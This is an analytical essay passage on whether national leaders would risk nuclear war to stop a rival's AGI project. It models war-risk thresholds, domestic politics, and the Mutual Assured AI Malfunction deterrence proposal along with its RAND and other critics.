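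The result depends on the five procedures being independent. If a single mistake would trigger either all five or none, the true risk is only about 0.15, which this leader would accept. A check that caught half the errors in each procedure would also cut the risk, to about 0.21, and a second, independent check would cut it to about 0.15. However, only procedures that the attack itself sets off count as a risk of attacking. If a crisis has already put both sides on alert, part of the danger exists whether or not the leader attacks.

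The unitary model can account for the extra risk, since a rational leader would use 0.30 from the start. But the leader would need to hear about that risk from the agencies whose procedures create it. Sagan found that military organisations often played down their accidents to avoid blame, which also made the accidents harder to learn from.

### Do wars start by accident?

Karl Mueller and others hold that wars do not start by accident. The historian Geoffrey Blainey likewise argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments choose to fight, though they often misjudge how long and bloody the war will be. On this view, the five procedures would cause frightening incidents, but leaders would choose not to escalate them to nuclear war, and the true risk would stay close to 0.10.

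The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence for this side. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had already agreed in principle to bomb the missile site responsible for any such loss, but Kennedy held back. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. In both cases an organisation did something its leaders had not ordered, and the other country's leaders stopped the escalation.

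The absence of accidental nuclear wars also puts a rough limit on the risk of one. Suppose nuclear powers have been through ten serious crises. If five procedures had each added a 5 percent risk in every crisis, the chance of avoiding an accidental war in all ten would have been about 8 percent, so 5 percent looks too high for past crises. At 1 percent per procedure, the chance would have been about 60 percent, so the lack of an accidental war would be unsurprising. Using 1 percent lowers the total risk in the example to 0.14, and the leader with a threshold of 0.20 attacks after all.

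Part of the dispute is over what counts as an "accident". A president who retaliates because of a false warning has chosen war, so Blainey could call the war deliberate, while Sagan would blame the warning system. The label doesn't affect whether the risk exceeds a leader's war threshold. Evidence of how often leaders hold back after a false alarm or an unauthorised attack, especially when they have only minutes to decide, would help distinguish between the two views.

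So far leaders have held back, but they had reasons to doubt that a major attack was under way. Kennedy could wait to see whether a second plane was lost, and Pakistan faced a single missile in peacetime. A government whose data centres had already come under missile attack would have much less reason to assume that a similarly ambiguous warning was a mistake.

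## How do domestic politics and the individual leader change the choice?

Falling behind in an AGI race could harm a leader more than it harms the country, because some leaders who lose office suffer exile, prison or death. This happens to about 8 percent of leaders who leave office in a regular way and 80 percent of those removed by a coup, a revolt or other irregular means. An elected president and a dictator with the same expectations about AGI could therefore face very different choices.

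### Leaders who gamble to stay in power

The public knows much less than its leader about a foreign threat, so it tends to judge a war by its outcome. Downs and Rocke (1994) modelled the consequences in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. To deter reckless wars, constituents have to remove leaders who lose wars, including some who made the best decision available at the time. But a leader who is already losing then has little more to fear from a worse defeat. The leader would be removed after making peace but might still recover by fighting on, and so continues a war that a well-informed public would end. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

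The temptation depends on what happens to defeated leaders. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and suffer exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. They had no reason to settle for one, so the wars they lost lasted longer and killed more people on both sides. Neither the United States nor China fits the mixed category well, so the strongest version of the argument doesn't obviously apply to either.

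Both studies are about wars already under way. To apply them to an AGI race, an analyst has to assume that falling behind is like losing a war and that an attack is like fighting on. Debs and Goemans (2010) come closer to the AGI case because they also cover bargains that would prevent a war. In their model, leaders concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous for them.

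### Does the gamble make sense if the leader might die?

Gambling for resurrection makes sense for a leader who already expects to lose office, because a worse defeat would add nothing to that personal loss. Nuclear war could add to it by killing the leader and most of the people who keep the leader in power.

A leader who cares only about their own fate might value removal from office at −20 and death at −100. Suppose decline means certain removal, a successful attack keeps them in office, and nuclear war means death. This leader attacks only if the risk of nuclear war is below 20 percent. The unitary state's threshold is 40 percent, so selfishness makes the leader more cautious in this case.

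A good bunker weakens the effect. If the leader expects an even chance of surviving a nuclear war and then losing office, the war has an average value of −60 for them, and the threshold rises to 33 percent. The leader's fate after removal matters more. A ruler who expects prison or execution might value removal at −80, and if nuclear war still meant certain death, that ruler would attack at any risk of nuclear war below 80 percent.

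So the gamble can extend to nuclear war if a leader expects to die either way, or doesn't believe nuclear war would follow. The gamble is easier to imagine at earlier stages of the conflict. Suppose a leader orders covert sabotage of a rival's data centres, and it fails and becomes public. If the leader stops, they will be blamed and the rival's programme will remain intact, while a larger attack might still succeed. This is very close to the situation Downs and Rocke modelled. The leader could reach the edge of nuclear war through several such decisions without accepting a large risk in any one of them.

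### The base case with an office to lose

Most leaders presumably care about both their country and their career. In the base case, waiting is worth −40. If the leader also values holding office at 20 and would lose it because of visible decline, waiting is worth −60. Attacking is still worth −100p, so the war threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

Now suppose the public would forgive decline but punish the leader for ordering an attack, however it turned out. Waiting is worth −40 again and attacking is worth −20 − 100p, so the threshold falls to 0.20.

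The last column of the table uses the more doubtful case from the expected-value calculation, which assumes a 50 percent chance of subordination and a 40 percent chance that the attack succeeds. In that column, "visible decline" means publicly losing the race, whether or not the rival turns its lead into a decisive advantage.

| What happens to the leader's office | Threshold if decline is certain and the attack works unless it brings war | Threshold if both are in doubt |
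|---|---|---|
| Neither choice affects it | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Visible decline costs the leader the office | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ordering the attack costs the leader the office | 0.20 | No attack at any risk |
| The leader loses it either way | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the doubtful case, fear of losing office raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.27. The leader may never face subordination but is sure to face angry voters or party elders, who may act long before anyone knows what the rival's AGI can do. A leader who would lose office for attacking never attacks in this case, because the office is worth more than the attack's expected benefit to the country, which is only 8 (a 40 percent chance of removing a danger worth 20).

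In the last row, a leader who is certain to lose office makes the same choice as the unitary state would. On these numbers, a leader facing removal is the most dangerous kind only if an attack could keep him in office.

These results depend on how the analyst counts the losses. If the leader also lost office in a nuclear war, in addition to the loss of 100, the 0.60 would fall to 0.50. The value of 20 for the office is no better founded than the −40, and some leaders surely value their office far more, relative to their country, than these numbers imply.

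### Public threats and the cost of backing down

A leader can also make restraint harder by threatening a rival. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, meaning punishment at home for retreating, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Suppose a president publicly demands that a rival stop a training run. If accepting the rival's refusal carries an audience cost of 10, the simple threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

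In Fearon's model, audience costs can also help prevent war. A leader who is bluffing has good reason to avoid them, so a leader who keeps incurring them is probably serious. The rival can learn this before anyone fires, but not from sabotage carried out in secret.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) adds that a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace that follows to last. In an AGI race, the commitment problem gives the losing state reason to expect that the peace won't last, which would make backing down harder at home as well as abroad.

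But it is unclear how often audience costs matter. Historical case studies have found few leaders who suffered politically simply for failing to carry out a threat. The public seems to care about national honour and resolve whether or not the leader has threatened anything, and authoritarian governments often don't interpret a democracy's threats the way the theory requires. If so, an ultimatum over AGI would add little to the political damage a leader already suffers from visible decline.

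### How much can an autocrat's colleagues restrain him?

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that many autocrats also face audience costs, because powerful insiders can coordinate to punish them and dislike seeing them back down. Weeks's later *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) tested how accountability to insiders affects whether regimes start conflicts. In civilian regimes with a powerful elite, insiders tend to be sceptical of force, and these regimes were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas answer to officers, who are readier to use force. In personalist regimes, nobody can reliably restrain or remove the ruler, and the people who rise to the top tend to be more willing to use force.

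China used to be a good example of the first type. *China in Xi's "New Era"* describes how the Communist Party adopted collective leadership after Mao to prevent another dictatorship, and how Xi Jinping is returning the country to personal rule. The Strategy Bridge's *Fewer Checks, More Balancing* concludes from research on regime types that this shift raises the risk of a miscalculated war. GIS Reports' *Xi's power consolidation and military calculus* reaches a similar conclusion after the removal in January 2026 of General Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* describes a slower process, in which early gains in power help a leader gain more. In Cambodia, Hun Sen took more than three decades to bring the ruling party under his personal control.

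Personal rule could make Xi either more or less willing to go to war. With no colleagues able to remove him, he could lose an AI race and stay in office, and in Debs and Goemans's theory a secure leader can safely concede. But officials who are afraid to contradict him may also exaggerate an attack's chances of success or play down its risks. He might also have a lot to fear if he lost power. The Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* notes that personalist regimes are usually short-lived, though Mao's and Stalin's were exceptions. Weeks's finding is an average over many dictatorships, most of which had no nuclear weapons and faced no nuclear-armed rival.

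Even a dominant ruler has to consider public opinion. The China scholar Jessica Chen Weiss, in Stanford FSI's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, says that the more central an issue is at home, the harder it is for Beijing to defy popular expectations, and the more likely foreign pressure is to backfire. If AI became such an issue, a public American demand to halt a project would make it harder for Xi to do so.

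### Beliefs and backgrounds

Two leaders with equally secure positions may still choose differently because their beliefs differ. In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark studied American and Israeli leaders who faced hostile nuclear programmes. She argues that whether leaders seriously consider preventive force depends on what they already believed, before taking office, about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and about the particular adversary. She compares, for example, Kennedy and Johnson, who differed sharply over China's bomb. Because these beliefs predate the decision, an analyst cannot choose them afterwards to fit it, as they could a reference point.

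Predicting a leader's choices from views formed before taking power is harder for AGI, since few of today's leaders had views on the technology by then. Their earlier views on related questions may help a little. In *The America We Deserve* (2000), Donald Trump wrote that he would consider a surgical strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities. As president he bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but negotiated with North Korea, which by then had them. This fits a leader who is willing to use preventive force but is much more careful when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons, though so few decisions would fit many other descriptions too.

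Elizabeth Saunders argues in *Leaders at War* (2011) that some presidents trace threats to the way another country is governed, and others to its foreign policy. She used the difference to explain whether presidents try to remake the countries in which they intervene, but it may also affect how they see a rival's AGI. A president of the first kind could see any AGI under Chinese Communist Party control as a threat, while one of the second kind would want to know what Beijing was doing with it.

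*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, statistically analyzes the life histories of more than 2,000 leaders. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. Xi was a uniformed aide to a senior military official from 1979 to 1982 and did not fight. Trump went to a military boarding school but never served. On this measure alone, Xi looks more prone to conflict than Trump, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. The pattern comes mostly from disputes far less dangerous than a nuclear crisis, and both men have held power long enough that their conduct in office is better evidence.

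### Would American voters punish nuclear use?

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that many Americans would support using nuclear weapons first, although analysts who expect public opinion to restrain a president often assume strong opposition. The survey described a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. The president could order an invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb. When the expected civilian deaths rose to 2 million, about 48 percent still did, and roughly 60 percent said they would approve if the president had ordered the strike.

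In an earlier experiment, reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino asked respondents about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred nuclear weapons when conventional ones would work equally well, but about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed.

These results make it doubtful that moral objections alone would do a president much political harm at home. They are much weaker evidence about an AI race, because neither target could fire nuclear weapons at American cities. The Iranian scenario also began with thousands of American deaths, while a preventive attack on data centres would come before any Americans had died. Voters who would accept the deaths of foreign civilians to save American soldiers might react very differently to a president who put Los Angeles at risk because of a forecast about AI.

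### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump has said repeatedly that the United States must win the AI race. At a summit in July 2025 he declared that America had started the race and was going to win it. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States leads China and will continue to, citing a *New York Times* report of 14 September 2026. Ten days after that report, Trump hosted Xi at a White House state dinner (The Straits Times, *US v China*, 2026).

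Xi's public language has been more measured. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called AI a strategic technology, warned of unprecedented risks, and told officials to face up to the gap with the leaders in AI and redouble their efforts. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI. Still, Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

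An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress or the defence secretary. In China, according to AI Frontiers, that authority belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is Xi. The individual leader is therefore important in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. But an attack on an AI programme would probably start with sabotage or conventional missiles, and more people would take part in those decisions and could object.

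American voters give Trump little reason to fear losing office over coming second in AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent wanted development as fast as possible. AI Frontiers reports that only 3 percent think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. The Constitution also bars Trump from being elected president again, so he has more at stake in his reputation and his party's future than in keeping his office. Public opinion could change quickly if a Chinese lead caused visible harm.

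AI companies push in the other direction. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Such lobbying could make decline look worse to a president than it is. The companies gain from subsidies and light regulation, but they do not necessarily want a war. Their data centres would be the obvious targets for retaliation, and chipmakers want to sell to China.

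Outsiders can only infer what either leader believes in private. According to AI Frontiers, policymakers appear to equate falling behind with a total loss of strategic agency, and leaders would not tolerate having even 59 percent of a rival's capability. Trump's National Security Strategy lends this some support by describing AI as deciding the future. But his administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A president who expected a Chinese AGI to subordinate his country would be unlikely to help supply the hardware, unless he thought the American lead was safe or that the sales would keep China dependent. Xi's admission of a gap is equally ambiguous. He may think China can live with it, or he may have wanted to frighten his officials into working harder.

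Trump's war threshold depends heavily on what he means by his slogan. Suppose an attack has a 40 percent chance of success. If he means the slogan literally, values subordination at −40 and sees a 90 percent chance of it if China wins, his threshold is about 0.23. If he means only that the winner will make more money, and values losing at −10, it is about 0.04. Orders to plan strikes on data centres, or to protect American ones against them, would be much better evidence than the slogan, but they could stay secret for decades, as the records of Kennedy's plans against China's bomb did.

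## What do proposals to deter AGI projects by sabotage assume about leaders?

Some strategists want governments to plan attacks on AI projects openly, because they expect the threat to stop the race. The best-known case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state completes a bid for sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

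Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival that builds superintelligence could threaten other states' survival. It may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They also think that AI projects are fairly easy to disable and very hard to protect. In their view, states are already in a situation of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which will hold without long treaty negotiations if governments recognise it.

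Their ladder of responses begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Next come missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To keep the regime stable, they want rivals to agree on what each rung means, improve their cyber options so that they don't need to use missiles, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections.

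A figure in *Superintelligence Strategy* traces possible outcomes of a US crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence. In the example path, the programme outpaces China, escapes sabotage and stays under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a programme and human extinction the worst.

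### Rational states and frightened ones

Most of the MAIM proposal treats "states" and "superpowers" as single rational decision-makers that want to survive. It assumes that when a government orders covert sabotage, its subordinates carry out the order as given, and the rival recognises the act as covert sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* places MAIM in the tradition of defensive realism, a theory of international politics in which states put their own security first.

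Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore forcibly prevent it. The step from fear to force depends on an assumption about how leaders respond to fear. Someone could accept that leaders will be afraid without accepting that they will use force. For example, Kennedy's government feared China's bomb, but Johnson's let China test it.

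Other passages assume that leaders may act out of fear or misjudge events. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Under the heading "Preserve Rational Decision-Making", they worry that a government might misread a cyberattack and escalate needlessly, and they want to keep AI chips away from rogue regimes. Deterrence therefore depends on rational leaders, even though part of the argument for it is that leaders under pressure may not be prudent.

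Beijing's reaction in the figure could fit either model. A rational government might infer from Washington's failed bid for dominance that it wants dominance, and prepare for the next attempt. A frightened or humiliated leadership might react just as strongly without making that inference. Given good evidence that the programme had ended, the rational government should calm down, but the frightened or humiliated one might not.

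### The same fear in 2023

Two years earlier, Hendrycks had used much the same fear to explain why states would be reckless. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine military leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that holding back means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They write that rational actors may accept the 10 percent chance of human extinction.

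If extinction is as bad as nuclear war in the base case (−100) and defeat is as bad as subordination (−40), holding back is worth −39.6. Going ahead is worth −10 if the weapons remove the danger of defeat, and −28 if they leave an even chance of it. The leader goes ahead in both cases, and would refuse only if extinction were much worse than defeat. If the weapons guarantee victory, extinction would have to be about ten times as bad as defeat. A leader who counts the deaths of everyone in every other country might easily consider extinction even worse than that, so calling it "rational" to go ahead assumes something about whose lives the leader cares about.

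Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a collective action problem, in which each side's sensible choice leads to disaster for both. In the 2023 example, a leader who fears defeat can avoid it only by taking the dangerous step. Under MAIM, leaders have the same fear, but they can disable a rival's project instead. They also have less to gain from racing, because the rival can disable theirs. The expected sabotage therefore restrains leaders even if they are no more cautious than before.

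A leader who would risk extinction to avoid defeat can make a very credible threat to sabotage a rival's AGI project, but the same leader may be very hard to frighten into stopping their own.

### When would the threat work?

Deterrence holds only if the state threatening sabotage prefers attacking to waiting and the racing state prefers stopping to being attacked. Let s again be the chance that sabotage works without nuclear war, and n the chance that it leads to nuclear war. If subordination is valued at −40 and the rival's project has an even chance of causing it, then by the earlier formula the saboteur attacks when n < s/4.

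Suppose the racing state values stopping at 0, having its project disabled at 0, and completing the project at 20.

Value of racing = 20(1 − s − n) − 100n

This is above 0 when n < (1 − s)/6, so at risks of war below that limit the state races even though it expects an attack. If the risk is above s/4, the saboteur would not carry out its threat. The threat works only between these two limits, which requires s to be greater than 0.4. At an 80 percent chance of success, the threat deters whenever the risk of nuclear war is between about 3 and 20 percent. At a 20 percent chance of success, it never deters, and at low risks of war the state races and the saboteur attacks.

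MAIM depends heavily on how well sabotage works, and its critics make their strongest case on this point. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) treat the United States and China mostly as rational states and doubt that either could carry out the threat of sabotage. Mazarr summarizes their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, saying that neither state could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes might also be able to block the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry.

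Their other objection is about misjudgement. Since nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Even a rational state can be wrong about a hidden project, but paranoia suggests leaders or intelligence agencies who see more danger than the evidence supports. The objection about targets implies that a government would hesitate to attack, while the one about paranoia implies that it would attack too readily. Both could be true of the same government, which could ignore a real danger for years and then panic over a false one.

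Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that mutual sabotage would deter as nuclear retaliation does, since a government can see a missile launch much more clearly than progress in a rival's lab. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more sympathetic and wants to repair MAIM by drawing clearer red lines, early enough to leave time to respond. All three assume that a state acts as a single rational actor, and object that it would lack information. A clearer red line would help such a state, but it would help less if a government's agencies disagreed about whether the rival had crossed it.

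*Against racing to AGI* argues that a leader will stop for fear of sabotage only if they expect the rival to regard the project as a mortal danger. If the rival does but the leader sees an ordinary commercial product, the leader carries on and the attack comes as a surprise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also imagine a state that fires missiles at the wrong data centre because its rival has started hiding its work. The states in these scenarios are rational but can be badly mistaken. The paper leaves open whether a regime of mutual sabotage or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear war.

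Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to critics by arguing that deterrence is still the best option available. They may be right even if most of the objections hold, because an unstable regime can be better than an unrestrained race. But their argument is about which policy to choose, and MAIM is an option only if leaders would attack rival projects and would stop their own when threatened, however bad the alternatives are.

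Distrust narrows the gap between the two limits. Suppose the racing state sees a one-in-four chance that it will be subordinated if it stops, because the rival might carry on in secret. Stopping, or having its project disabled, is then worth −10, and the state races whenever n is below (1 − s)/4. The threat can now deter only if sabotage works more than half the time. Inspections would make stopping safer, and in this calculation they help more than any other measure that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

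### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would give up the threat of sabotage. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so neither side will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" with four parts: promises not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, continued investment so that neither side falls far behind, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing and defending the AI industry. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. Frelinger and Mueller also look to a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

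Resilience makes an attack less attractive. If it cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 10 percent, the highest risk of war the saboteur will accept falls to 2.5 percent. But the racing state will carry on at any risk of war below 15 percent, so resilience makes war less likely by letting the race continue. That's a good tradeoff if Mazarr is right that the race has no decisive finish. If he is wrong, a frightened government will still be afraid but will have lost its less drastic options.

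Mazarr also assumes that leaders are fairly rational. He accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he expects leaders to recognize that AI progress is gradual and uneven, and to be calmed by this. As evidence, he notes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat. This evidence comes from governments that have not yet been seriously alarmed. He admits that crossing a single profound threshold could change everything, and that there is too little trust for promises alone to reassure leaders.

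### Is a lead harder to give up than a hope?

Under prospect theory, the risk of nuclear war that the racing leader would accept depends heavily on whether that leader already counts the lead as the country's own. The next table gives the highest risk at which each leader would still act. The saboteur sees an even chance of subordination and measures losses from the present position. The racing leader measures losses either from the present position or from one that is higher by 20, the value of the completed project.

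| Leader | Sabotage has a 40 percent chance of success | Sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteur, expected value | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Racing leader, expected value | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Saboteur, prospect theory | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Racing leader, prospect theory, lead still a hope | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Racing leader, prospect theory, lead already counted as the country's own | 0.08 | 0.03 |

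A leader who only hopes for a lead gives up easily, because racing offers a possible gain but also risks catastrophe. With moderately reliable sabotage, the threat deters this leader when the risk of nuclear war is between about 1 and 4 percent. A leader who already counts the lead as won keeps racing at any risk below 8 percent, but the saboteur will attack only below 4 percent, so the threat can't deter this leader at any level of risk. With very reliable sabotage, the threat can deter both. The smallest figures are the least trustworthy because the theory's formulas are less reliable at very low probabilities, but the difference between the two leaders is large.

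Blocking a future lead should therefore provoke a rival less than taking away a present one, which agrees with Levy's view that deterring a gain is easier than undoing one. American leaders who assume they are ahead are more likely to treat superiority as already theirs, so under MAIM, Chinese threats should deter them less than American threats would deter China. A saboteur who waits for proof that the rival is close to superintelligence will probably be trying to take away something the rival already regards as its own.

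Prospect theory gives less reason for optimism about what happens after an attack. A government whose leading project has been wrecked has suffered a fresh loss, and people who haven't accepted a loss tend to gamble to recover it. The government might rebuild in greater secrecy, sabotage the attacker's projects in return, or both. MAIM is meant to convince it instead that racing doesn't pay.

### Can agencies keep sabotage limited?

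The escalation ladder looks orderly on paper because it assumes a single decision-maker. In a real government, spies, cyber units and missile forces would be responsible for different rungs, and each would have its own plans and its own idea of what counts as a small step. The victim's agencies would have to work out which rung the attacker was on. They might mistake a covert operation for an accident, or recommend a response to an accident they took for sabotage.

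MAIM requires rivals to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge. But a cyber unit that reveals how it would get into a data centre helps the defender keep it out, whereas a missile force can parade its weapons without making them less useful. The agencies responsible for cyberattacks and other lower-level sabotage therefore have good reason to hide the capabilities that MAIM requires them to reveal. The government might end up demonstrating missiles instead, because it can show them safely.

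Sabotage would also have to continue. *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and chips keep improving whatever happens to a particular data centre, so attacks would slow progress for a while but probably not stop it. Suppose each operation carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. A leader who accepts risks of up to 10 percent, judging each operation separately, would approve them all. But with four operations a year for five years, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear war is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A unitary state would consider this total risk from the start, but an agency that submits each operation for separate approval has no particular reason to mention it.

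Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies learn to keep out hackers and insiders, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to expand their cyber options for this reason. It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the advantage could shift several times during the race.

*Against racing to AGI* applies to MAIM a remark that Kennedy reportedly made when he heard that a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union in 1962, that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. In the organisational model, that person could be a commander who never heard that the red line had moved, or an engineer who restarts a training run that two governments had agreed to pause.

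### Could a leader absorb a publicly known attack?

A leader who suffers secret sabotage can blame faulty equipment and do nothing. After a public attack, the leader has to explain why a foreign government wrecked the country's most advanced AI project and got away with it. Suppose doing nothing after a public attack carries a penalty of 10 at home, nuclear war has a value of −100, and retaliation avoids the penalty but carries some risk of nuclear war. The leader then retaliates if that risk is below 10 percent. If the attack stays secret, there is no penalty to avoid, so this leader has no reason to accept any risk of war.

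This conflicts with the demand for common knowledge, because a threat that everyone knows about makes it harder for the victim to pretend that nothing happened. A government might get around the conflict by advertising that it is ready to sabotage but denying each operation, as governments do with espionage. But once two countries have publicly promised to sabotage each other's AI projects, every serious breakdown at a data centre will look suspicious, and opposition politicians or nationalist commentators will say so.

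There is little evidence on whether leaders can tolerate such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent for covert sabotage. The worm spread beyond its target and became public in 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, although American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and much to lose from a war with the United States, so it had far more reason to tolerate sabotage than China or the United States would.

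The Intercept (2026) reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones openly struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. It calls these the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran. This response in kind, within days, slightly supports the idea that leaders can match an attack without escalating. But the countries were already at war, Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons, and nobody was trying to stop an AGI project, so the case provides very little evidence about a peacetime strike on a nuclear power.

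Leaders would also differ in how easily they could hold back after an attack. One who had promised voters victory in the AI race would find it hard to call the loss of a data centre tolerable. A secure autocrat could suppress or deny the news, at least for a while. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends building data centres far from cities. This would help any leader who wanted to hold back, because the public would probably demand less retaliation if an attack destroyed equipment but killed no one.

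### Stokes on striking Chinese data centres

The idea of deterring AGI projects by sabotage reached a wider public in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, an Asia specialist at CNAS who worked in the Obama administration. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the work as a call to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centres. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) said the United States should bomb them.

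CNAS's own summary is much milder and does not mention bombing. It recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, along with diplomatic channels with China, ways to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first. The full text does mention strikes. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. So he wants Washington to study strikes among other measures, and the German headline is wrong to present this as a call for war.

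Stokes's premises would give a rational unitary state a fairly low war threshold. CNAS finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and that a state with AGI might fail to convert it into power. If the chance of subordination is only one in eight and a strike has a 40 percent chance of working, the threshold is about 2 percent. The risk of war from a strike on a nuclear power's homeland would very likely exceed that. CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, which makes it hard to say when a president would have to decide.

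The exercise matters more under the organisational model. Robert Johnson's 1963 and 1964 studies of a Chinese bomb helped persuade Washington not to attack, and an exercise on AGI might do the same by showing how little anyone knows about the targets. It might also produce a tested plan, with forces assigned to it, that a frightened president could order within hours. The result depends on whether the people running the exercise are free to conclude that there is no good option.

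China's leaders also have to consider their own public. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media condemned the idea and compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism. After telling the public that such a strike is like terrorism, Beijing would find it harder not to respond to one. State media may also have wanted to deter Washington by showing that Beijing would be under this pressure.

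## What do the RAND studies and the formal models assume?

RAND researchers doubt that a superpower could sabotage its rival's AI industry well enough to deter it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, their colleagues Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how likely a state is to attack. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and consider its politics. They set out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, apply them to AGI, and draw on three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

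A second version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war unlikely, but it says that preventive "attacks" are likelier to come from a state protecting a monopoly, where the first version said preventive "war". The change matters because a cyberattack that the victim tolerates is an attack but not a war, so a monopolist could sabotage its rivals for years without going to war with any of them.

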